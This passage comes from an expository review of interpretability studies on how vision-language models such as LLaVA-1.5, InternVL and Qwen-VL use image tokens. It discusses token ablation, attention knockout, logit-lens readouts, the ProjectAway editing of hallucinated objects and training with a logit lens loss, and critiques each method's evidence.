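Geometry explains part of this. Shrinking the dog's 4 by 4 block by one token on each side leaves a 2 by 2 block to remove, so twelve of its sixteen tokens stay. Shrinking it by two leaves nothing to remove, and the model receives the original image. The dataset includes objects as small as 0.4% of the image, the area of about two patches, so many of the shrunken masks must have been empty. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't report how many were, or whether they left these objects out of the average.

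Empty masks can't explain the whole result, though. Masks shrunk by one token still removed an average of 3% of image tokens, or about 17 per image, and most of these must have come from larger objects. For those objects, the outer tokens seem to be enough.

The random removals suggest that the model can identify an object from almost any sizeable part of it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed 48% of all image tokens at random, including about half of each object's tokens on average, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B's classification accuracy fell only to 54.8%. When Neo and colleagues removed 250 of the 576 tokens at random, none of the yes/no answers changed. Information about what an object is must therefore be spread redundantly over its tokens.

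The arrangement of the image tokens hardly matters for naming the object either. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens before they entered the backbone, LLaVA-1.5-7B's classification accuracy rose slightly, to 62.4%, but its localisation score fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. When they shuffled only the tokens within the object, both scores stayed about the same. They also copied randomly chosen object tokens into the ring around the object, and the models drew larger boxes to match. LLaVA-1.5 seems to place a box based on which positions hold object tokens, but not on which part of the object each token shows. InternVL was more sensitive to shuffling within the object, which lowered its localisation score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

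A token may matter even if removing it has no effect, because other tokens can carry the same information. InternVL-3.5, for example, encodes each large image both as tiles and as a reduced copy. Removing the object's tokens from the reduced copy alone lowered classification accuracy by 9.5 points, and removing them from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Removing them from both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Testing only one copy at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model relies on these tokens.

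False objects may depend on far fewer tokens than real ones. In an example from *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (Che, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 described apples and oranges on a fruit stand that had neither. Removing three image tokens eliminated both from the description and added the kiwis that were actually there. The example shows that removing very few tokens can change an answer, but one selected picture can't show how common this is.

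### Register tokens hardly matter for naming objects

Removing the register tokens, which might have summarised the whole image, broke only two of 39 descriptions in LLaVA-1.5, three of 90 question-answering replies and none of the yes/no answers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that classification accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points in any of their models, and it rose by 1.4 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

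The video results agree, with one apparent exception. The image version of LLaVA-OneVision lost 15.3% of the open-ended answers when 13 register tokens were removed, but it also lost 14.8% when 100 random tokens were removed and 14.7% when 900 were. Since the loss barely changes with which tokens are removed or how many, it probably comes from something else in the test, such as answers that vary from one run to the next.

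One likely reason is that the average register token barely differs between images, as Fan and colleagues found, so replacing these tokens loses little.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that register tokens hold the identity of individual objects. They are a weaker test of whether register tokens hold information about the whole scene, because the filters exclude objects that the model could name from the surroundings and each question is about a single object. A better test would be to ask the model whether a photograph shows a kitchen or a beach, with and without the register tokens.

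### The same tokens can matter for one question and not another

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from LLaVA's developers, tested whether a model needs an object's tokens to judge where that object is relative to another. They used 614 photographs from What's Up, a dataset of simple scenes with two objects, such as one household item to the left of another. The models had to draw a box around each object and choose the correct relation from four options.

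The ablation test for relations is informative for only one of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which chose the right option 96.1% of the time before any ablation. LLaVA-1.5-7B started at 24.8%, which is no better than guessing, so removing tokens couldn't make it much worse. The 13-billion-parameter version started at 40.2%.

Liu and colleagues removed the tokens of the *target*, the object whose position the question asks about. Qwen2.5-VL's score for drawing a box around the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on relations fell only to 94.8%. When they also removed a one-token buffer around the target, the box score fell to 2.6% and accuracy on relations to 89.7%. Removing the other object's tokens had similarly little effect on relations.

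They conclude that judging a spatial relation requires a rough idea of the layout but not precise outlines. The experiment fits that conclusion, but the model may simply have inferred the removed object's position from the one that remained, since each scene contains only two objects and they removed one at a time. If the plate is on the right side of the photograph, a mug beside it is probably on the left, and the model can work this out without seeing the mug. The block of average tokens that replaced the mug might also show the model where it was. Removing both objects at once would test the first of these explanations.

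The experiment also tests whether a large hole in the image disturbs the model wherever it is. Removing random tokens can't test this because they are scattered over the image, whereas object tokens form a solid block. When Liu and colleagues removed the target, Qwen2.5-VL could still draw a box around the other object almost as well as before, scoring 86.3% compared with 86.6%. The hole itself apparently doesn't disturb the model, and the damage is specific to the object whose tokens are missing.

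### What removal can't show about the decoded word

Ablating the dog's tokens at the input removes its colour, texture and outline as well as anything that would later decode to "dog". If the model then fails to mention the dog, its answer must have depended on something at those positions. The word the lens decodes there at layer 25 might be part of what the model uses, or a side effect of the same information.

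The readout and the answer can also diverge. When Neo and colleagues ablated the background tokens behind the apples, the number words remained. Because they measured match rates only on much larger objects, the results don't show whether removing the objects with the most readable tokens does the most damage.

To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced all of an object's tokens with the input embedding of its name, such as "towel". In the video version of LLaVA-NeXT, this raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 17.3% to 82.9%, while inserting the wrong word lowered accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model reasons with concepts in a form close to language.

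But the open-ended questions ask which object someone used, so the inserted word is the answer. A language model can copy a word from its prompt whether or not it normally turns image tokens into words, so the result shows only that the model can use a word placed at an image position. Asking for the towel's colour would rule out copying, but the model also couldn't infer the colour from the word "towel".

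A closer test would compare tokens within the same object. A researcher could remove the dog's tokens that later decode to "dog" and, in a separate run, remove the same number of the dog's tokens that don't. Krojer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with readable and unreadable tokens, but it was inconclusive. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the readable tokens might contain more information of every kind about the dog. To test the effect of the word itself, a researcher would have to change only the part of the hidden state that points towards "dog", in the layers where the lens can read it.

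## Blocking attention to find when the answer draws on image tokens

Replacing the dog's tokens at the input shows that the answer depends on something at those positions, but not when the model uses that information or which later positions collect it. Information moves between positions only in the attention steps, so researchers can narrow down the layers and positions involved by leaving the image tokens intact and blocking attention to them from chosen positions in chosen layers. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this technique, *attention knockout*, for text models in 2023.

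### How a knockout works

In each attention step, the model computes a query vector q(r) at the position that reads and a key vector k(s) at each position it might read. Let R be the reading positions and S the positions they may no longer read. In a blocked layer, the score between two positions becomes

score(r, s) = q(r) · k(s) / √d + M(r, s),

where d is the length of the two vectors, and M(r, s) is −∞ if s comes after r, or if r is in R and s is in S. Otherwise it is 0. The first condition is the ordinary causal mask, and the second is the knockout, which blocks attention in the same way.

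Softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one. If the last token position gives 20% of its attention to the dog, 10% to the rest of the image and 70% to the text, blocking the dog raises the other two shares to 12.5% and 87.5%. Some of the damage from a knockout could therefore come from this extra weight on other positions.

Researchers usually block several consecutive layers at once, because the model may copy the same information through attention more than once. Suppose the last position attends to the dog's tokens in layer 12 and again in layer 22. Blocking either layer alone might not change the answer, but blocking both would remove the information. Information can also travel indirectly. A question word could attend to the dog's tokens in layer 8, and the last position could attend to that word in layer 18 without ever attending to the image. A drop in accuracy is good evidence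 that the blocked connection mattered in those layers. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the information may have moved already or taken another route.

### What the last position reads directly

Neo and colleagues applied attention knockouts to LLaVA-1.5 on the same 100 questions as their ablation tests, again starting the reply with "It is a". The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct when the last position could not attend to certain image tokens.

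| Image tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one-token buffer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two-token buffer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except the object and one-token buffer | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

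Blocking attention to the object has almost no effect in the first windows and the largest effect in layers 15 to 24. Blocking attention to the rest of the image matters most in layers 1 to 10. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model takes in context in early layers and extracts information about the object in later ones. They find a similar pattern in LLaVA-Phi with a sliding window.

The sample is small: if the model began with 90 correct answers, as it apparently did in the ablation test on these questions, a difference of 0.01 in the table is about one answer. The 0.82 for layers 15 to 24 would then be 74 of 90. Its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.73 to 0.89, which includes or touches the values for the neighbouring windows. The windows also overlap, so the loss from blocking layers 21 to 31 could come entirely from layers 21 to 24.

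Two thirds of the answers survived even when the last position couldn't attend to the object tokens or their buffer in any layer. Replacing the same tokens at the input broke 78 of 90 answers. If both tests started from the same 90, blocking attention broke 30, so at least 48 answers depended on those tokens but didn't need the last position to attend to them directly.

That information could have travelled through the question, through other image tokens, or through the words "It is", which precede the last position and can also attend to the image. Neo and colleagues didn't block any of these text positions. They also never blocked the last position from attending to the whole image at once, so their table doesn't show how many answers would stay the same without that direct access.

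### The route through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the question's tokens are an important intermediate step between the image tokens and the answer. (They are a different group from the one behind *CircuitProbe*.) They used 5,525 questions of six types from GQA, most of which the models answered correctly. Their main results are for the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time, centred on each layer in turn, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

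Blocking the last position from reading the image made little difference, except for a slight effect on one question type. Blocking the question's tokens from reading the image had a much larger effect. The answer's probability fell by about 60% on average when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4. There was a second drop around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two.

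They then split the image patches into those showing the objects mentioned in the question and all others. The other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and the objects' patches for most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant objects, and that the last position collects this information in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, less information came from the other patches in the first stage.

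The evidence for the last step is weaker. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, but it also hid what the user asked from that position. That alone would lower the probability, even if the question's tokens held no information about the image.

These percentages also can't be compared directly with Neo and colleagues' table. If the right answer's probability falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, it may still be the top prediction, and a measure of accuracy would show no change. (Zhang and colleagues' printed formula has the two sets of positions the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would stop the image from reading the question, which the causal mask already does. Their description and results fit the intended version.)

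In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer replies. They asked InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, to describe about 80 COCO photographs, both normally and under a knockout. They had GPT-4 list the objects in each description, then compared the two lists using F1, which combines the share of the knockout list that is also in the normal list with the share of the normal list that the knockout list recovers. Because GPT-4 doesn't always identify objects consistently, even a harmless knockout scores only about 0.8.

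Blocking attention from the reply tokens to the image tokens in every layer gave a score of 0.4. The model could still name prominent things, using only the image information already in the tokens of the prompt "describe the image". It mentioned a cat in a sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste, and in another picture it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel under it. The model seems to need direct attention from the reply to the image tokens to include such details.

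When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to zero. The model apologised that it couldn't see an image, even though the reply's tokens could still attend to it. The researchers take this as proof that the prompt's tokens are essential as a summary of the image. A simpler possible explanation is that, without any trace of the image in the prompt's tokens, the model begins with an apology and continues it, so it never names an object. Beginning the reply with "The image shows a" would test this.

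Restricting all reading of the image to layers 20 to 40 gave scores of 0.75 to 0.81, close to normal. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same trends but needed a larger share of its network, layers 4 to 20 of 32.

### What the model can do and what it normally does

Neo et al. and Zhang et al. seem to disagree about whether the last position needs to attend to the image tokens directly. Salazar, Frank et al. (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argue that both direct and indirect routes exist and that blocking attention can make the model switch between them.

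To find whether a model normally relies on the text tokens or the image tokens, researchers ran it on two images with the same question and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Suppose the first image shows a dog and the second a cat. If copying the text tokens' states from the cat run into the dog run changes the answer to "cat", the model was relying on information in those tokens. If the answer stays "dog", it was relying on the image tokens.

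On Neo and colleagues' object questions, copying all the text tokens' states in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B left the answer in line with the image tokens for 59 of 61 pairs of photographs. On questions about how two objects are placed, 91% of answers followed the text tokens instead. Naming an object also relied partly on the text tokens when the prompt listed possible answers. This partly explains the disagreement, since half of Zhang and colleagues' question types offer a choice of answers, whereas Neo and colleagues ask an open question about one object.

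The knockouts alone would not have revealed this difference. Blocking the last position from the whole image in every layer didn't lower accuracy on the object questions (it rose by 1.4 points), even though the copying experiment indicates that the model normally reads the image directly for them. The text tokens evidently hold enough information for the model to answer without reading the image directly. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise and inserted the text states from the original run, the model still named the right object 82% of the time.

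They report that their main findings extend to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model's backup route may be weaker, since Neo and colleagues' narrower block already eliminated a third of the answers.

The length of the reply also matters. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B counting questions about drawn scenes and photographs. When the model answered immediately, blocking attention from the answer's positions to the image did not lower its accuracy, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same block did lower its accuracy. On the drawn scenes, the loss became small once the model had written 64 tokens, and it disappeared if the prompt already stated the objects' colours. Tests with one-word answers can therefore understate how much a long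 description depends on attending to the image directly.

### Whether a few image tokens hold a summary

Image tokens can also attend to earlier image tokens, so the model could gather information about the whole picture in the last few of them. According to Neo and colleagues, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in a 2024 study of factual questions about images. Basu and colleagues suggested that a consistent subset of late image tokens might summarise the visual information.

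Neo and colleagues tested the idea on the bottom row of the image, the 24 tokens from 552 to 575. They blocked attention from these tokens to the other 552 image tokens. All the answers stayed correct, whichever layers they blocked it in.

This is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need to build a summary in the bottom row to name an object. It leaves two other possibilities open. CLIP may have stored a summary in the bottom row before the image tokens reach the backbone. The model could also normally use a summary but, when it is missing, read the object's own tokens, which the knockout left readable.

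The different tasks could explain the disagreement. A factual question requires the model to recognise something and then recall a fact about it, and Salazar and colleagues' results show that the route from image to answer can change with the question. But Neo and colleagues didn't test factual questions, so this explanation is only plausible. A more direct experiment would let the text tokens attend only to the bottom row of image tokens, then compare how many factual and object questions the model still answers correctly.

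Newer evidence makes it harder to dismiss summary tokens altogether. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) examines prompts with example images, in a model whose image grid has ten columns. The features that best separate the classes are concentrated in a few *sink tokens*, which attract a lot of attention and sit at fixed positions in the image. The text token that collects the visual information attends more to these sinks than to the object. Their fixed positions suggest that the sinks act as a general-purpose store, which need not be in the bottom row.

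In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) systematically removed image tokens and found that only a small subset of the tokens on the main object contributed to the flow of information into text, along with some tokens unrelated to the object. Many tokens with high attention weights did not contribute.

*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on TextVQA fell by more than half when text tokens were blocked from attending to the 10% of image tokens with the strongest attention links to the text. Blocking up to 90% of the image tokens, starting with those with the weakest links, made little difference. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, which often covers only a few patches, so the important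 10% may be the patches that contain the writing.

### The attention heads that matter

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked the direct route and the route through the question together by preventing every position after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. This shows when the object's tokens stop being needed, but not which position collects the information.

In both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, blocking attention in the early to middle layers hurt classification the most, and blocking it in later layers had little effect. In InternVL-3.5-8B, classification declined most when attention was blocked in the middle to later layers. Blocking one layer at a time left classification largely unchanged, which suggests that the model collects information about the object over several layers.

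They then looked for the individual attention heads responsible, using 50 images with and without the object. They ran the model on the version without the object and inserted one head's output from the run with it. The score for each head is

mediation fraction = (P_without − P_inserted) / (P_without − P_with),

where P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which for a one-token answer is one divided by its probability. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 without the object and 0.5 with it, the perplexities are 10 and 2. A head that brings the perplexity down to 4 scores (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75.

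Most heads scored close to zero. The important ones were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. The difference is smaller as a share of depth: the ranges cover 34–50% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and 44–61% of the 36 layers in InternVL's backbone.

Only two of the ten most important heads for classification in LLaVA were also among the top ten for drawing a box around the object. Switching off the classification heads still made the boxes much worse, so the model seems to identify an object before determining its extent.

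### Patches are most readable after much of the reading is over

In LLaVA-1.5, the logit lens finds the most class words at about layer 26, but by then much of the information has already left the image tokens.

| Event | Source | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens take in the wider image | Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0–4 of 40 | 0–10% |
| Question tokens take in the relevant objects | Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | About 10 of 40 | 25% |
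| Most of the important heads | Schaumlöffel and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11–16 of 32 | 34–50% |
| Reading the image matters most for descriptions | Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4–20 of 32 | 13–63% |
| Answer becomes readable at the last position | Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | About 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Largest loss when the last position can't read the object | Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15–24 of 32 | 47–75% |
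| Class word most often readable on the object | Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.7 of 33 | 78% |

The boundaries are approximate. Zhang and colleagues' layer numbers, for example, are the centres of nine-layer windows. The exception is the answer's readability, which they measured layer by layer by applying the logit lens to the last position. The answer word's probability at that position rose sharply around the middle of the network, and in later layers the capitalised form mostly replaced the lower-case one.

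One explanation is that the readable word is a late by-product. The backbone keeps transforming the image tokens after other positions have attended to them, and pushes them towards the vocabulary because its late layers do this to text. A state at layer 26 can affect the answer only if a later position attends to it in one of the few remaining layers. The small effect of late blocking in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation.

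Alternatively, the image tokens may contain the information from the start, and the logit lens detects it late. Other lenses find related words in the same tokens from the earliest layers on, which supports this explanation. Attention could then have carried the dog's identity to the question's tokens around layer 10, long before the image tokens' representation lined up with the output vector for "dog".

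The explanations are compatible, and for LLaVA-1.5 the most likely account seems to be a combination in which image tokens encode the object's identity early in a form the lens can't decode, other positions collect that information in the first two thirds of the network, and the image tokens' representations then keep getting closer to the word's. The peak also exaggerates the gap a little, because the lens can decode some patches before layer 26, and other positions could draw on them in that state. Blocking attention from all later positions to the object's tokens only after layer 26 would test whether the most readable states contribute anything. Neo and colleagues' last window starts too early to show this.

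The gap may be smaller in some newer models. Salazar and colleagues could still change Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to object questions by swapping the image tokens' states deep into the network, and they conclude that the last position reads the object in later layers. Those layers may overlap with the ones where patches become readable.

### Later positions read keys and values

The timing is less puzzling given what attention transfers. No position reads the decoded word at a patch. For an image position j, each attention head in layer l computes

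k(j) = K · Norm(h(j, l − 1)) and v(j) = V · Norm(h(j, l − 1)),

where K and V are matrices that the model learned and Norm is that layer's own normalisation. The *key*, k(j), helps determine how much attention the position receives, and the *value*, v(j), is what the head copies from it. The unembedding matrix W doesn't appear in either formula.

In the toy model from earlier, the normalised state was (1.4, 1.0, 0.2) and the row for "dog" in W was (2, 1, 0), so the third number doesn't affect the score for "dog". A head that copies only the third number would pass on information that the score doesn't depend on, and would miss everything that makes the score high. A state can therefore be useful to later positions without being readable as a word, and a state that is readable as a word may not be useful to them.

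In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied the value vectors at image positions, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They took these vectors from every head and layer and tested how well the vectors alone could outline objects or match points between images. One test compared each patch's value vector with the model's representation of a class name and marked the closest patches as the object.

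Outlining objects from the values worked best at layers 14 to 15, about halfway through the 28-layer backbone, and then became much less accurate. Matching points between images improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily. The best values scored higher than the adapter's output on every task, for example 54.6 against 51.1 for outlining named objects. That comparison favours the values somewhat, because Liu and colleagues picked the best result from many heads and layers.

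This result fits the knockout results better than the logit lens curve does. The information that attention heads can copy from the values is most useful for locating objects around the middle of the network, close to the depth of LLaVA-1.5's important heads. However, the models differ, and a successful test on the values shows only that heads can copy the information.

Liu and colleagues also found that some keys hardly change from one image to the next. These keys were common in the early layers and appeared again in the late ones. Blocking attention from the text to the corresponding image positions in the last ten layers raised the score on POPE, the object-presence test, from 78.1 to 81.2, but blocking it in the early layers made the model much worse. At least some of what LLaVA-OneVision draws from image positions in the late layers therefore harms its answers, even though many models'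 patches are easiest to decode there.

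## Changing what image tokens encode, by editing or by training

An edit changes one direction in a token's hidden state and leaves the rest in place, so it is a closer test of whether the part that resembles the word "dog" matters. Ablation and knockout can't show this, because ablating the dog's tokens replaces everything at those positions and a knockout hides everything there. If the model stops mentioning the dog after the edit but still describes the lawn and the ball, the edited direction probably helped to identify the dog.

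Training allows a different test. Researchers can reward image tokens for decoding to the right words and then check whether the model's answers improve.

### How ProjectAway edits image tokens

Jiang and colleagues designed an algorithm called ProjectAway to remove an object from a model's captions. It has five steps:

1. Run the object's name through the language backbone as text, and save the hidden state at the name's last token in a chosen layer. This is the word vector t. For "hot dog", it comes from "dog", whose state also reflects the "hot" before it.
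2. Run the image through the model up to another chosen layer, and take the hidden state k of each image token.
3. For each image token, compute the dot product p = k · t.
4. If p is zero or negative, leave the token unchanged.
5. If p is positive, replace k with k − α × (p / ‖t‖²) × t, where α is the strength of the edit.

The remaining layers then run as usual. The edit applies to image tokens everywhere in the picture but never to text positions.

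Suppose an image token is (3, 1) and the word vector is (1, 0). Their dot product is 3, and the squared length of the word vector is 1. Editing with a strength of 1 gives (3 − 3, 1) = (0, 1), which removes the token's component along the word vector and leaves the other component unchanged. Jiang and colleagues use a strength of 3.5 for LLaVA, which gives (3 − 10.5, 1) = (−7.5, 1). This reverses the component along the word vector and makes it two and a half times as large.

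Reversing the "dog" component may work partly by adding evidence against a dog, since a picture of an empty lawn would presumably give tokens with little or no "dog" component rather than a large negative one. Jiang and colleagues found that stronger edits removed more hallucinated objects, so setting the component to zero evidently doesn't produce the full effect.

The reversal also lengthens the example token from about 3.2 to 7.6. Because the next layer normalises its input, the unchanged second number then has less effect. This side effect is probably small in a real model, where most of a token points in directions other than t. A token whose cosine similarity with t is 0.1 would become only about 3% longer.

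### False objects disappear and real ones mostly stay

Jiang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP caption 5,000 random COCO images. They counted an object as hallucinated if the caption mentioned it but the human annotations didn't include it. They then edited out the mentioned objects, first one at a time and then all together, and checked whether each was missing from the new caption.

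| | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the edited image tokens | 19 | 1 |
| Layer of the word vector | 21 | 2 |
| Strength | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinated objects removed, one at a time | 86.0% | 83.3% |
| Hallucinated objects removed, all together | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| Correct objects removed, one at a time | 6.9% | 16.2% |
| Correct objects removed, all together | 8.3% | 15.0% |

Editing out all the hallucinated objects left the number of correct objects almost unchanged (15,053 before and 15,061 after for LLaVA), partly because Jiang and colleagues chose settings that preserved correct objects. They tried every pairing of layers on 500 images and ruled out any that reduced the number of correct objects, which excluded most pairings for InstructBLIP. They chose the edit strength under the same condition, since at high strengths captions became nonsensical and lost both real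 and hallucinated objects. The gap between 86.0% and 6.9% therefore applies to a strength that leaves the rest of the caption intact.

The total number of hallucinated objects fell much less than the removal rates suggest. In LLaVA's captions, it fell 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. If 72.8% of the original hallucinations disappeared, about 1,190 remained, so roughly 2,160 of those in the edited captions must have been new, or about two for every three removed. In one example from InstructBLIP, the original caption of a coastline mentioned boats and people. The edited caption mentioned neither, but described several cars along the coastal road.

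This replacement makes it harder to tell how specific the edit is. A hallucinated object may be only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so almost any disturbance might change what the model writes. Che shows that removing a single image token makes LLaVA-1.5 drop both a hallucinated baseball glove and a hallucinated mobile phone from a description. An edit of the same size along a random direction, or along the vector for an unrelated word, would show how many hallucinations disappear without targeting. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a control.

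They tested two other models, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, using the logit lens to decide which objects to remove. On 500 images, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned stayed the same.

### Why real objects resist the edit

The logit lens gives the names of hallucinated objects lower probabilities than those of real ones, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they appear more weakly in the image tokens. But the algorithm subtracts each component in proportion to its size. At a strength of 1, it reduces a component of 3 and a component of 0.3 to zero, and at 3.5 it pushes the larger one further into the negative. A strong "dog" component alone therefore wouldn't keep the algorithm from removing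 a real dog.

The model's confidence in the word it outputs could still affect whether an edit changes that word. Suppose an edit lowers the score for "dog" by one point while the model generates the caption. If "dog" was only 0.2 points ahead of the next candidate, it falls behind, but if it was five points ahead, it stays first. Real objects probably have larger margins because the model has more evidence for them. Much of that evidence may lie outside the single direction that the algorithm edits. The dog's tokens also represent fur, ears and a collar, and the picture may also show a leash or a food bowl.

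Real objects in LLaVA may also survive because the edit comes late, at layer 19. By then, later positions have already attended to the unedited image tokens in all the earlier layers, including layers 11 to 16, where Schaumlöffel and colleagues found most of the attention heads that matter for naming objects. The edit can't remove what those heads have already copied. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the InstructBLIP edit happens at layer 1, before almost all of this attention, and 84% of the real objects still survive it.

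In the knockout experiments, blocking late attention to an object hardly affected the model's ability to name it. In LLaVA, however, an edit at layer 19 removes most hallucinated objects, and it can change the caption only through attention in later layers. Late attention to the image therefore seems to matter for objects the model has low confidence in, even if it matters little for clearly visible ones. This fits the finding by Liu, Kamath and colleagues that blocking attention to certain image positions in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision improved its answers about which objects were present.

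### The edit tests the logit lens only indirectly

The word vector t is a hidden state from text, whereas the logit lens scores "dog" with the word's row in the unembedding matrix W. These two vectors can point in different directions, because the hidden state at "dog" helps the model predict what comes after the word, while the row of W is there to make "dog" itself score highly.

In the two-dimensional example, a strength of 1 changed the token from (3, 1) to (0, 1). If we ignore the normalisation and the row for "dog" in W is (1, 0), the word's logit falls from 3 to 0. If the row is (0, 1), the logit stays at 1 even though the edit removes all of t from the token. Real rows probably lie between these extremes. Jiang and colleagues measure success by the captions, so their removal rates don't measure how much the readout changed.

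ProjectAway tests LatentLens more directly than it tests the logit lens, because LatentLens also compares image tokens with hidden states from text. A closer test of the logit lens would subtract the row of W for "dog" in the layers where "dog" is readable, then check both the readout and the caption.

Swapping one object for another would also be more convincing than removing one, because general damage might make a model leave out "dog" but would rarely make it write "cat". *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes such an edit. It removes each image token's component in the direction of the first concept and adds the same amount in the direction of the second. If the directions for "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the token (3, 1) becomes (0, 4). The edit succeeds if the model then recognises the new concept.

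### Training image tokens to name their own patches

Instead of editing a finished model, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Preserving Localized Patch Semantics in VLMs*, trained image tokens to decode to the right words. They later retitled the paper *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*. For an object named by the word v, their *logit lens loss* is

average over object tokens of −log p(v) + average over all other image tokens of −log(1 − p(v)),

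where p(v) is the probability that the logit lens gives to v at that token in the last layer. The first part is small when the dog's tokens decode to "dog", and the second is small when the other tokens don't. Suppose an image has two dog tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 for "dog", and two lawn tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0. The first average is 1.04 and the second is 0.05, so the loss is about 1.09. Because the two groups have separate averages, a dog that covers 16 tokens counts as much as the 560 tokens around it.

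Esmaeilkhani and Latecki added half of this loss to the ordinary loss on the answer's text. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the sum, training the adapter and a small set of weights added to the language backbone. They froze W, so the model could lower the loss only by changing the hidden states.

They mark the object tokens with bounding boxes, which include some background. For the plate described earlier, the loss would train the tokens at the corners of the box to decode to "plate" even though they show the table. They state that the loss doesn't suppress related words such as "kitten" on a cat, but this isn't quite right, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1, so pushing "cat" towards 1 pushes every other word towards 0. The trained readouts should therefore be more accurate as labels but less varied than the "swe", "diam" and "cross" that Neo and colleagues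 found on a single sweater.

### Whether ordinary models lose track of where things are

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that attention mixes image tokens with text tokens as they pass through the backbone, and that this mostly destroys the link between an image token and its patch. They designed the loss to solve this problem.

The mixing they describe can't happen in the models they study. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes an input that usually starts with the system message, followed by the image tokens and then the question. The fixed system message is therefore the only text the image tokens can attend to. Information flows from the image to the later text, but copying it doesn't remove it from the image tokens. If image tokens lose their connection to their patches, the cause must be mixing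 with other image tokens or the way the layers transform each token.

The ablation experiments show that location matters when image tokens enter the backbone, since removing an object's tokens does far more damage than removing random ones. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki cite this result but suggest that the information becomes harder to recover in later layers. The ablations don't test that, because they act on the input. Work by Liu, Kamath and colleagues gives the idea some support. In LLaVA-OneVision, they could outline objects most accurately using value vectors from about halfway through the backbone, and much less accurately using those from later layers.

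The paper's own baseline suggests that at least some layers keep much of the information about location. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL's readouts had an overlap score of 63.2% for outlining objects in RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each refer to one object in a photograph. The score should be much lower if the image tokens had mostly lost their connection to their patches in every layer. But the baseline appears to follow Jiang and colleagues' method, which takes the highest probability from any layer, so the score doesn't show how much of that connection survives to the last layer. The most plausible version of the premise is that some models' image tokens become less tied to their patches in the late layers. Whether this harms the answers depends on how heavily later positions still use the image tokens from those layers.

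### Readouts improve more than answers

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same images and questions but omits the logit lens loss. RefCOCOg is a version of RefCOCO with longer phrases.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With logit lens loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of readout with object, RefCOCO | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Overlap of readout with object, RefCOCOg | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
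| Correct boxes in the written answer, RefCOCO | 90.1% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct boxes in the written answer, RefCOCOg | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
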